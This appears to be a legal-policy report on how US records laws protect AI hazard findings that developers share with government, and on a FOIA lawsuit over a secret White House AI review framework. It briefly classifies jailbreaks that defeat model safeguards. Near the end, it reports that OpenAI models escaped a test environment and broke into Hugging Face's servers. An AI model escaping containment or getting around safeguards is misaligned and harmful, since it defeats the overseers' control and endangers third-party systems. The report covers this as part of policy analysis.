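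However, both parts use Exemption 4's definition of protected information. The rule solves the problem of who produced a test result, but a hazard finding would still have to be commercial to be protected. Protection for joint results is also optional and temporary. The Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) tells laboratories to mark protected results with a notice showing the production date and the five-year limit.

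It is less clear whether the rule also keeps information out of lawsuits. In a 2013 patent case against the government, the company Hitkansut demanded records of CRADA research. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the court had to consider whether the rule creates a privilege against such demands or only a temporary exemption from FOIA.

A developer needs the right kind of agreement to benefit from these protections, and the published evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have a different kind. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) called each company's agreement with CAISI's predecessor a "Memorandum of Understanding". Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. In May 2026, after CAISI renegotiated them, a spokesperson said that they "reflect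 updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The legal form of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is unknown. NIST called them "agreements" when it announced them in May, but it has used the term CRADA for another CAISI agreement. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a CRADA with a nonprofit that builds software for testing models without exposing confidential data.

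A developer with a memorandum could argue that the agreement's substance matters more than its title. The statute defines a CRADA broadly, as an agreement under which a federal laboratory and a partner contribute resources such as staff or equipment to specified research. The 2024 memoranda promised collaborative research, and NIST (2025) said that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security problems in their systems. But the agency would have to explain why it chose a memorandum when it knew how to sign a CRADA. A developer that wants this protection should ask specifically for a CRADA before testing begins.

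### The government's internal discussions

Exemption 5 covers memorandums and letters within or between agencies that a private party could not normally obtain in a lawsuit against the government. These include advice from government lawyers, and opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before making a decision. If officials disagree about whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a covered frontier model, the agency can probably withhold their emails. The exemption generally doesn't protect facts, such as test results, that the agency can separate from the discussion.

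A developer's own messages have a more basic problem, because the developer isn't an agency. Courts have made an exception for outside consultants, treating their advice as internal when the agency relies on them much as it would on its own staff. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Interior Department was deciding how to allocate scarce water in Oregon and California, and had consulted Native American tribes that claimed some of it. Irrigators who wanted the same water asked for the tribes' communications. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend the consultant exception to the tribes, and held that Exemption 5 did not cover the communications, because the tribes were seeking a benefit for themselves at the expense of others.

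A developer that asks for a shorter review, or lobbies officials to approve its preferred trusted partners, seems to be in much the same position as the tribes. It has a direct interest in the decision, and its competitors may lose if it succeeds.

The argument for protecting a technical hazard report is somewhat better. A developer can answer officials' questions without seeking a benefit, and in 2008 the D.C. Circuit protected advice about rules for military trials that the Pentagon had requested from outside lawyers. But those lawyers weren't reporting on a product they planned to sell. An independent laboratory that the government hired to test the model would have a stronger claim than the developer to be a consultant.

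### Danger to life

Exemption 7(F) best fits the real reason for keeping hazard findings secret. It lets an agency withhold law enforcement records if their release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety, even if the danger doesn't involve the submitter and the record isn't commercial.

The difficulty is showing that the agency compiled the record for law enforcement purposes, which can include preventing crime as well as investigating it. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the US section of the International Boundary and Water Commission withhold maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Mexican border failed. The commission's US section feared that terrorists could use the maps to choose a target, and the court accepted that the agency had compiled them for law enforcement purposes.

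CAISI could argue that its tests also help prevent attacks. But it is a research and standards body, and its agreements are meant to improve products and inform the government about AI capabilities, which sounds more like research than law enforcement. The FBI could make that argument more easily. Under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, a record can qualify even if an agency first collected it for another purpose, so a hazard report could gain protection when the FBI adds it to an investigation. However, sending every report to the FBI as a precaution might alarm developers more than the risk of disclosure under FOIA.

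Courts have also disagreed about how precisely an agency must identify the people in danger. In 2008 the Second Circuit rejected a claim that releasing photographs of detainee abuse would endanger a vast, unspecified group of soldiers and civilians. The Supreme Court vacated that decision after Congress passed a law to protect the photographs. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case about the government's plan for shutting down cellphone networks in an emergency, that the agency did not have to identify specific people. That approach would suit a hazard finding, since nobody can know in advance whom an attacker will target.

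### The flaw report and the biology-risk assessment

The developer with five items to protect should consider sending its flaw report to the Department of Homeland Security with the required marking. The critical infrastructure law fits well if hospitals or power companies use the software, but much less well if the flaw is in a video game. The law also lets the government warn the companies at risk while protecting the source and any proprietary details, so secrecy need not prevent a fix.

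A developer could lose the critical infrastructure law's protection by sending an identical report directly to CAISI. Someone could request CAISI's copy, and the Commerce Department could not rely on that law for information it received separately. It would be safer to submit the report to Homeland Security first and let that department share it, since the law's protections continue when agencies pass the information on. Exemption 7(F) could be a backup for a flaw in medical equipment, but it would be harder to use for a flaw that only let criminals steal money.

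The biology-risk assessment is harder to protect. Public health is part of critical infrastructure, but the assessment describes how someone could make a pathogen rather than a weakness in a hospital or laboratory, so the law may not cover it. A CRADA might cover it if a court accepted that safety information about the model was commercial. Even then, protection for results of joint research would end after five years, when the information might still be dangerous.

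Classification has no such fixed five-year limit, and the assessment fits the category for weapons of mass destruction. It is probably safest for government scientists to run the most sensitive tests themselves in a classified setting, or for the government to commission the developer to run them under a written agreement that gives the government control of the results. If the developer emails its own assessment to CAISI, officials may have little to rely on except Exemption 4 and a debatable claim that the government controls the information.

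## Does the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law cover AI hazard findings?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) strongly protects reports of specific software flaws, whether a person or an AI model found them. It may not cover a finding that a model is generally good at hacking, and it appears not to cover biology-risk assessments. The law has lapsed twice since September 2025 and is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

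According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Congress passed the law after incidents such as the 2014 Sony Pictures hack, to protect companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI. Any conclusion about how it applies to AI models is therefore inferred from its wording, and some of these inferences are much safer than others.

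### What companies can share

Section 1503 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code lets a company share a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure with the federal government or other companies, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose and must protect classified information. The act does not require companies to share information or to respond to warnings they receive.

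Section 650 of the U.S. Code defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list. The list includes a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a method of defeating a security control, and the actual or potential harm from an incident. It ends with a catch-all for "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", as long as no other law prohibits disclosing it.

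A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, even if nobody has exploited it yet. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security of a system or the data on it.

A defensive measure is a tool or technique applied to an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. A software patch is probably an example. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems without their consent. A cybersecurity purpose means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability.

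### Immunity from lawsuits

Section 1505 requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against private entities for sharing or receiving an indicator as the law prescribes. Private entities include nonprofits, so an open-weight developer that sells nothing can benefit. A state university might not qualify, because the definition mentions state bodies only when they provide utility services such as electricity or water.

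The immunity covers only the act of sharing. If the maker of the flawed software sued the developer for telling the government about the flaw, the court would have to dismiss the case. But the immunity would not protect the developer if criminals used the model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued over the decision to release the model.

Section 1507 preserves agreements between companies, so an AI developer that had promised to keep flaws in another company's software secret might face a breach of contract claim if it reported one. It is unclear whether the immunity would defeat that claim.

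The law also gives immunity for monitoring computer systems for threats, but not for operating defensive measures, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) noted. If a developer let its model automatically repair a customer's network and the repair went wrong, the law would not protect the developer.

### Exemption from public records laws

The FOIA exemption, in section 1504 of the U.S. Code, covers indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the federal government under the act. Officials must withhold this information "without discretion", and it is also exempt from state and local records laws.

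This wording appears to qualify the law as an Exemption 3 statute, because it leaves officials no choice about withholding the information and cites the relevant part of FOIA. The law is not on the Justice Department's list of court-approved statutes, but this is probably not a serious problem because the text is so clear.

The same section could also help with Exemption 4. If a developer designates an indicator as its commercial, financial and proprietary information, the law requires the government to treat it as such. Without the designation, it could be hard to show that a flaw in free software written by volunteers is commercial information. The designation takes only a line of text, so a developer should include it whenever it shares something under the act.

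The exemption protects only what someone shares with the government, a limit that resembles the hearing-aid problem under Exemption 4. If CAISI's own staff use a model to find a flaw, no company has shared that flaw, and the exemption probably does not apply. A developer that finds the flaw itself and reports it is in a better position.

A flaw report could still become public in a criminal trial. Section 1507 allows disclosure in a prosecution when another law requires it, for example if a defendant is entitled to see the evidence.

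### Privilege and trade secrets

An opponent in court normally cannot demand a company's privileged exchanges with its lawyers, but the company can lose the privilege by showing them to an outsider. Under section 1504, sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive any privilege or end trade-secret protection.

If a developer's lawyers had analyzed a flaw, the developer could therefore send the government the part of their analysis that describes it and still withhold that part from a plaintiff. The rule refers only to the federal government, so sharing the same analysis with another AI company could still waive the privilege.

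### Limits on regulators

Federal, state and local authorities may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over those activities. Authorities with specific authority over cybersecurity threats may use the indicators to inform rules on the security of information systems.

Officials may also use indicators for other listed purposes, including preventing a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and prosecuting fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. The word "lawful" also weakens the limit on regulators, because an agency could argue that the conduct it wants to punish was unlawful and so the limit never applied.

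### Conditions and channels

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat. It can check for this information itself or use software. This is usually easy because indicators are mostly technical, according to Mondaq's *DHS and DOJ Release Updated Guidance for Sharing Cyber Threat Indicators*. A developer should still check its test logs, since a model that breaks into a system may copy names or email addresses. The company must also protect the indicator against unauthorized access.

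To receive immunity, a company that shares an indicator electronically with the federal government generally also has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. Exceptions cover follow-up messages about an indicator the company has already shared, and a regulated company's messages to its own federal regulator about a threat. The president can designate another agency to run an additional process, but not the Defense Department or its National Security Agency.

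The FOIA exemption and the limits on regulators do not seem to depend on using the Homeland Security process. They apply to anything a company shares with the government under the act, and under section 1507 of the U.S. Code, the act cannot be read to require use of that process. CNAS likewise describes protection from lawsuits as an additional benefit of using Homeland Security's channels. A developer that emailed a flaw report directly to CAISI would therefore probably keep the FOIA exemption but lose the immunity from lawsuits.

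The disadvantage of CISA 2015 is that Congress designed it to spread information. Homeland Security's process automatically passes indicators to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Indicators that arrive another way must go to the same agencies as quickly as practicable. The government also sends threat information to companies, partly through the Automated Indicator Sharing program, which connects participants' computers in real time.

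A developer that uses the law can therefore expect officials to refuse FOIA requests for its report, but many people may still read it. This is a risk if the report describes an unpatched flaw in widely used software, because each additional reader could leak it. The developer can reduce the risk by attaching restrictions, since companies that receive an indicator must respect any lawful limits the sharer sets on its use.

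### Testing the definitions on the five items

Of the five items that the developer planning an open-weight release gives the government, only the flaw report clearly qualifies. A flaw that lets attackers into widely used software is a security vulnerability, and instructions for using it describe a method of exploitation. The safest inference about how the law applies to AI is that a flaw found by a model still qualifies, because the definition does not depend on how a flaw is found.

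The definition of an indicator covers only information that is "necessary" to describe or identify the flaw. If the report also explains how the developer trained the model to find flaws, that part is probably not an indicator, and the agency would need another exemption to withhold it. A developer should therefore describe each flaw in a separate document.

The developer must also have a cybersecurity purpose. A developer that reports a flaw so that the software's maintainers can fix it clearly has one. It is less clear that a developer has one if it submits the flaw to show officials how capable its model is, so that they can decide whether it is a covered frontier model. If the developer does want the flaw fixed, saying so in the report would help.

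It is doubtful whether the law covers a general finding that a model is good at hacking. A score such as 40% on a set of hacking tasks identifies no vulnerability and describes no method, so the developer would have to rely on the catch-all for attributes of a cybersecurity threat. It could argue that criminals may use the model to attack computers, and that the model's skill is an attribute of those attacks.

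A requester could answer that the law defines a threat as an "action", and a model is a tool someone might use to take one. The requester seems to have the better argument, because on the developer's reading, information about almost any powerful computer might be a cyber threat indicator. But a court could sympathize with the developer, since the finding is useful to defenders and the catch-all is broad.

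More specific findings are easier to protect. An account of how the model combined several weaknesses to take over a test network should qualify for protection because it describes a method of exploitation, even though the model's score on the hacking tasks might not qualify.

Jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's own safeguards, are harder to classify. The law covers methods of defeating a "security control", which it defines as a control that protects an information system or its information. A safeguard that stops a model from helping hackers arguably fits this definition, although the systems it protects mostly belong to other people. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen doesn't protect information systems, so the law might cover a jailbreak that unlocks help with hacking but not one that unlocks only help with biology. By the same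 reasoning, a description of the hacking safeguards might qualify as a defensive measure.

The biology-risk assessment appears to fall outside the law, because the law's definitions concern the security of computers and data. The law mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of threats that officials may use indicators to prevent. A passage about a flaw in a DNA supplier's ordering software could qualify as an indicator, but the rest of the assessment would not.

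The training method, the release date and the list of defenders are also poor candidates because they do not describe a threat or a way of stopping one. A developer could call the weights a defensive measure if the model finds and repairs flaws, but that argument is weak when officials receive the weights to test the model rather than to protect a system with it.

### Should the law name AI?

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law would benefit from new definitions, for example to cover distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. One possible reason the law doesn't clearly cover these attacks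 now is that it excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and a copier may do little more than that.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, said in November 2026 that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). One of the office's 16 policy options was long-term liability protection for sharing information.

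The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could expand the definitions or make them general enough to cover future technology. So far, Congress has mostly argued over how long to renew the law and whether to add a provision on online speech. Daniel wants a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give lawmakers time to update it for AI.

An amendment that named AI could settle whether hacking scores and jailbreaks count as indicators. It would do little to protect the biology-risk assessment unless Congress also extended the law beyond cybersecurity.

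### GOLD EAGLE

The government's new clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, handles software flaws found by AI, the type of finding CISA 2015 covers best. The White House announced it on July 14, 2026, under section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Companies take part voluntarily.

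The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse exists because AI models can produce more reports of flaws than people can easily sort, and different models may report the same flaw. It checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps decide what to fix first. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clearinghouse then discloses flaws through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It also coordinates scanning so that participants don't all search the same software.

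The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse had already begun accepting reports when the White House (2026) announced it. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations prioritize repairs.

The announcement cites the government's "existing authorities" as the basis for GOLD EAGLE and does not name CISA 2015. But the executive order gives companies no immunity or FOIA exemption, so they need a statute to protect what they send, and CISA 2015 is the obvious one. If CISA 2015 lapsed, the clearinghouse could keep operating, but companies would lose its protection for new reports.

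Immunity also generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's process. A report sent through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of that department, could therefore qualify, while one emailed to a Treasury official might not. This is an inference from the statute. Wiley lists liability and confidentiality among the things companies should consider before joining. A developer should ask officials to confirm in writing that they will treat its reports as information shared under CISA 2015.

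### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress originally gave the law a ten-year term and has since extended it for short periods, mostly through government funding bills.

| Period | Status of CISA 2015 |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under the first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
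| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under the second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under the third extension |

Congress passed the third extension in early September, before the second expired, so the law did not lapse that time. On November 23, Bureaucracy Times reported that the law was still set to expire on December 11.

Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected. Under section 1510 of the U.S. Code, the protections continue for authorized actions taken before the law expired and for information obtained through them. If a developer reports a flaw on December 10 and someone requests the report in January, the FOIA exemption should still apply.

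Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), published during the first lapse, explained that companies could still share new information, but without the law's protections. This is a problem for pre-release consultation, which can last for weeks, because the law could lapse partway through. For example, a developer that gave the government access to its model on November 25 for 30 days could report one flaw with full protection and another, in the last two weeks before release, with none. It would then have to rely on other laws, such as the critical infrastructure law or Exemption 4, to protect the second report.

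It is less clear whether the law protects information that companies shared during the two lapses. The extension that Congress passed in February 2026 replaced "September 30, 2025" with "September 30, 2026" in section 1510, as PolicyRisk's *§1510 Effective Period* (2026) shows. Read literally, the amended section kept the law in force without interruption from December 2015. Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the renewal as retroactive.

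An opponent could reasonably reply that the law doesn't protect information shared during the lapses. American courts generally presume that a law is not retroactive unless Congress clearly made it so, and guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still lists both lapses, according to Bureaucracy Times. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had also introduced a separate bill that would have expressly made the liability protections retroactive, so the opponent could argue that Congress knew how to write such a provision and chose not to. A company that shared a flaw during a lapse has a reasonable claim to protection, but it shouldn't count on it.

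### The dispute in the Senate

Members of both parties support a long renewal. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee. He says he will support a long renewal only if Congress also adopts his amendment to stop the government from trying to restrict speech on social media.

Paul objects to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's past work on online disinformation, which he says threatened free speech. The Biden administration denied this. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Peters has also proposed extending the law through fiscal 2035 without changes.

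Supporters have tried to bypass Paul through the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version includes a ten-year renewal of the law, but the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision, arguing that AI had shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and an attack. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials also want a straightforward extension.

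Starks noted that a change in the committee's leadership could alter the law's prospects in 2027. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his bill to extend the law for ten years. A leadership change in 2027 would not help a developer that wants to report a flaw in late December if Congress lets the law lapse again.

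## What happened when someone asked for the government's records?

The government has already cited CISA 2015 to withhold AI records, though its own officials wrote them. In *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a nonprofit sued for the rules of the review that Executive Order 14409 set up. In October 2026 officials listed 30 records and withheld all of them. Some of their reasons look weak, especially CISA 2015, but their claim to protect companies' customer lists looks stronger and matters more to developers.

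### From refusal to lawsuit

On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary framework on time but would not publish it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. An official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mitchell reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving.

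On August 7 Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury Department, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the framework's full text and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It also asked what legal authority each program had and which companies were involved. The group did not ask for models or hazard findings and sent no request to CAISI.

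The group asked the agencies to expedite its requests, which FOIA requires when an organization that mainly informs the public shows an urgent need for the information. ONCD replied that it would take more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite a request.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction (an early court order) requiring the agencies to produce the records by September 30. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases but argued that the records would soon be too old to be useful.

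Protect Democracy wanted the records quickly, in part because CISA 2015 was then due to expire on September 30. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, and the group wanted Congress to know how the clearinghouse worked before deciding whether to renew the law. The government later cited CISA 2015 as a reason to withhold the framework.

In mid-September the Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages but redacted nearly all of them. The pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

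On September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It now asked for documents identifying only the trusted partners, rather than every company that had joined either program or that officials had considered. It still wanted the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, and the legal authority for both programs, Bot Mutiny reported.

The October refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The agreement seems to have settled what the agencies would search for and when they would answer. An agency that agrees to look for a record can still claim it is exempt.

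### Thirty records, sixty pages

ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30, with a letter and a Vaughn index. It withheld every page, and it claimed that it could not separate out anything for release. Bot Mutiny summarized the entries:

| Records | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
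| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even without the records, the index shows that officials were approving trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they must have started without its final text. The only record they offered on the legal authority for either program is a draft from before President Trump signed the order.

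The index also has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms, although the Treasury houses the clearinghouse and is one of the defendants. Officials may never have given AI companies written terms, or the search may have missed them. Protect Democracy could ask the court to order a better search.

### Can a framework be a cyber threat indicator?

CISA 2015 is probably the government's weakest reason for withholding the framework. The law's FOIA exemption covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures shared with the government. Officials wrote the framework, so nobody shared it with them. The framework also appears to consist mostly of procedures, such as how long a review lasts and who may use the model, rather than descriptions of software flaws or ways to exploit them.

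The government could argue that parts of the framework are defensive measures. The access logs and high-security storage that officials described in August would protect a model from theft, and the three labs that commented on the draft may have suggested some of them. This argument could justify withholding a few sentences, but it's hard to see how it would justify withholding all seven pages.

FOIA Advisor, a website that tracks FOIA decisions, has reported that the 2016 amendments led one court to stop requiring agencies to separate out and release the harmless parts of records properly withheld under Exemption 3. If the judge in this case agreed, a few protected sentences might be enough to keep the whole framework secret.

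The messages about trusted partners fit the law slightly better, because the government says it derived the names from customer lists that companies had submitted. But a customer's name does not identify a threat. Officials could answer that hackers would target organizations known to have early access to a powerful model. But being useful to an attacker does not make the list a cyber threat indicator, any more than it makes a data center's street address one.

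A ruling on this point could affect developers outside the case. CISA 2015 is not on the Justice Department's list of court-approved statutes, so this judge might be the first to interpret its FOIA exemption. If the judge accepted the government's broad reading, developers could more easily protect a model's hacking scores, which fit the definition poorly. A rejection probably wouldn't weaken protection for reports of specific flaws, because those fit the definition on any reading.

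### The classification claim

In its letter, ONCD also invoked Exemption 1, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, and with Executive Order 14409, which classifies only the benchmark and the threshold for covered frontier models, not the framework.

Both accounts could be true, because officials can classify a record after someone requests it, and they may have done so between August and October. If they classified the framework from the start, the official's remark was misleading and the August 4 meeting needs explaining, because only people with security clearances may see classified information. The phrase "grave damage" makes this harder to explain, because it is closest to the standard for top secret information, "exceptionally grave damage".

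The briefing alone does not defeat the classification claim, because telling a few companies something in private doesn't make it public. The government still has to show that the framework meets the conditions for classification. Judges usually defer to officials about the danger of disclosure, but FOIA lets them read disputed records in private, and these are only seven pages long.

Parts of the framework may deserve classification, particularly if it describes the threshold. But Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) expressly excluded classified information, including the benchmark and the threshold, from the request. Officials could black out those passages and release the rest. To withhold other parts, such as the rules on applying to become a trusted partner, they would need to explain separately how releasing them would endanger the country.

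The 28 messages raise a similar problem because officials sent them to AI labs, mostly by email, which is an odd way to handle classified information unless they used a secure system. The government's best answer may be that officials can classify a list of unclassified names if the combination reveals something sensitive. A full list of the organizations with early access to a powerful model might qualify.

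### Exemption 5 after the August briefing

Exemption 5 lets officials keep their internal debates private, but generally not the rules they end up applying. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not cover an agency's "working law". Whether it covers the framework therefore depends partly on whether the framework is finished.

The evidence is mixed on whether the framework was final. The White House called it complete, but Forlini wrote that companies had reviewed the "current draft" and that it was unclear whether officials had finalized it. The index describes the executive order as a draft but apparently doesn't describe the framework that way. Officials were still approving trusted partners in mid-September, which suggests that they were using the framework by then. If so, it shouldn't count as a draft just because they might revise it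 later, since agencies often revise final rules.

Showing the framework to companies also weakens the claim that it is an internal document, because AI developers, like the tribes in the Klamath case, are outsiders with their own interests.

The letter also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final decisions as well as drafts, and can cover documents held by an agency. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed his own FOIA request for the framework. He overstated the privilege's limits when he told Mitchell that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege".

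But showing documents to outsiders can weaken a claim to this privilege too. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit held that the White House had waived privilege over documents it voluntarily showed to outsiders, though not over related material. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development that officials had circulated widely within the government. In this case, officials presented the framework to companies that would have to decide whether to follow it. The government's position would be somewhat stronger if officials only described the document and let nobody keep a copy.

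The draft executive order is much better protected from disclosure because it is plainly a draft and includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Industry representatives commented on some version of the order before Trump signed it, and that protection could be weaker if officials showed them this version.

### Are the trusted partners a customer list?

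The government claimed Exemption 4 for the names of the trusted partners because they came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. Courts have long protected such lists and, as the Boeing case showed, the names may still be exempt even though officials put them into their own messages.

The claim is weaker for any names that did not come from a developer. If officials removed some customers and added organizations of their own choosing, the final list partly reflects a government decision. The messages may also include conditions for access or officials' reasons for rejecting an applicant, which would reveal little about a developer's business. A judge could let ONCD black out the customers' names and order it to release the rest.

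Protect Democracy might then learn how officials choose trusted partners without learning who the partners are. That would not satisfy Arthur Rothrock, who runs Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software on leading AI models. He said in a sworn statement supporting the lawsuit that about 100 organizations reportedly had early access, and that he couldn't find out whether his competitors were among them.

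Developers may find it somewhat reassuring that ONCD was willing to defend their customer lists. But officials had their own reasons to keep these records secret, so the case is weak evidence of how hard an agency would fight for a developer if it had no such reasons.

### The case for publishing the rules

Most reasons for protecting a developer's information do not apply to the framework. Publishing the length of a review or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner would not reveal anyone's training method or help a criminal exploit a flaw.

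The secrecy may even hurt developers. According to Axios, the framework should set out the confidentiality and nondisclosure rules that apply when the government gets access to a model. A developer that did not attend the briefing can't read those rules, but would want to before handing over a model, because an assurance of privacy can strengthen a claim under Exemption 4. Conner also says the secrecy leaves unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which a company that works with Britain's AI Security Institute would need to know.

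More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that the government would probably lose public trust if it governed such an important technology without accountability. Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that a company that officials exclude can't find out why.

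Without the criteria or the list of partners, outsiders would also have little chance of noticing if officials favored a political donor. Protect Democracy raised favoritism as a concern in its request, citing a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had taken a close interest in how much companies were donating to his political causes. The group offered no proof that donations had affected any decision about an AI model.

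*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, although Forlini reported that Nvidia, a leading developer of open-weight models, and some smaller companies attended the August 4 briefing. In sworn statements supporting the lawsuit, two investors said the secrecy was discouraging new companies. One of them, Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, which funds businesses that test AI systems for safety, argued that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknowable one. Both investors want the court to order disclosure. Investors often have to guess at future rules, but less often at existing rules that their competitors may have seen.

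California state senator Josh Becker told the court that state lawmakers were considering AI cybersecurity standards that might overlap with the federal framework, and that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see".

Independent safety researchers also want to know what the government tests for. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of the incident in August. Protect Democracy argued that researchers working to prevent another such incident could not tell whether the federal review checks for this kind of behavior.

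### The government's reply

Officials have said little in public beyond the October letter and the two reasons that defenders of the secrecy gave in August. They could also argue that a developer that knew exactly how the review worked might adjust a model to stay just below the threshold, and that a foreign intelligence service could use details of the storage arrangements to plan a theft. They could add that the framework is voluntary, so nobody has to obey a rule they haven't seen.

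The first two arguments justify redacting parts of the framework, rather than withholding all of it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, similarly told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. The argument that the framework is voluntary is less convincing because the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. Protect Democracy wrote that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Rothrock's company, which was using both models, received no notice.

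Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and there appears to have been none by early December. If the dispute continues, the government will have to support its claims with sworn statements that also explain how its own framework could fall under a law about sharing information about cyber threats.

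## Can shared information be used against the developer?

Information shared with the government can usually be used against the developer. A FOIA exemption lets an agency refuse a request from the public, but it doesn't stop other officials from acting on the information, Congress from asking for it, or someone suing the developer from demanding it in court. CISA 2015 and the critical infrastructure law put some limits on how shared information can be used, but they mainly help with reports of specific software flaws.

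### Other agencies

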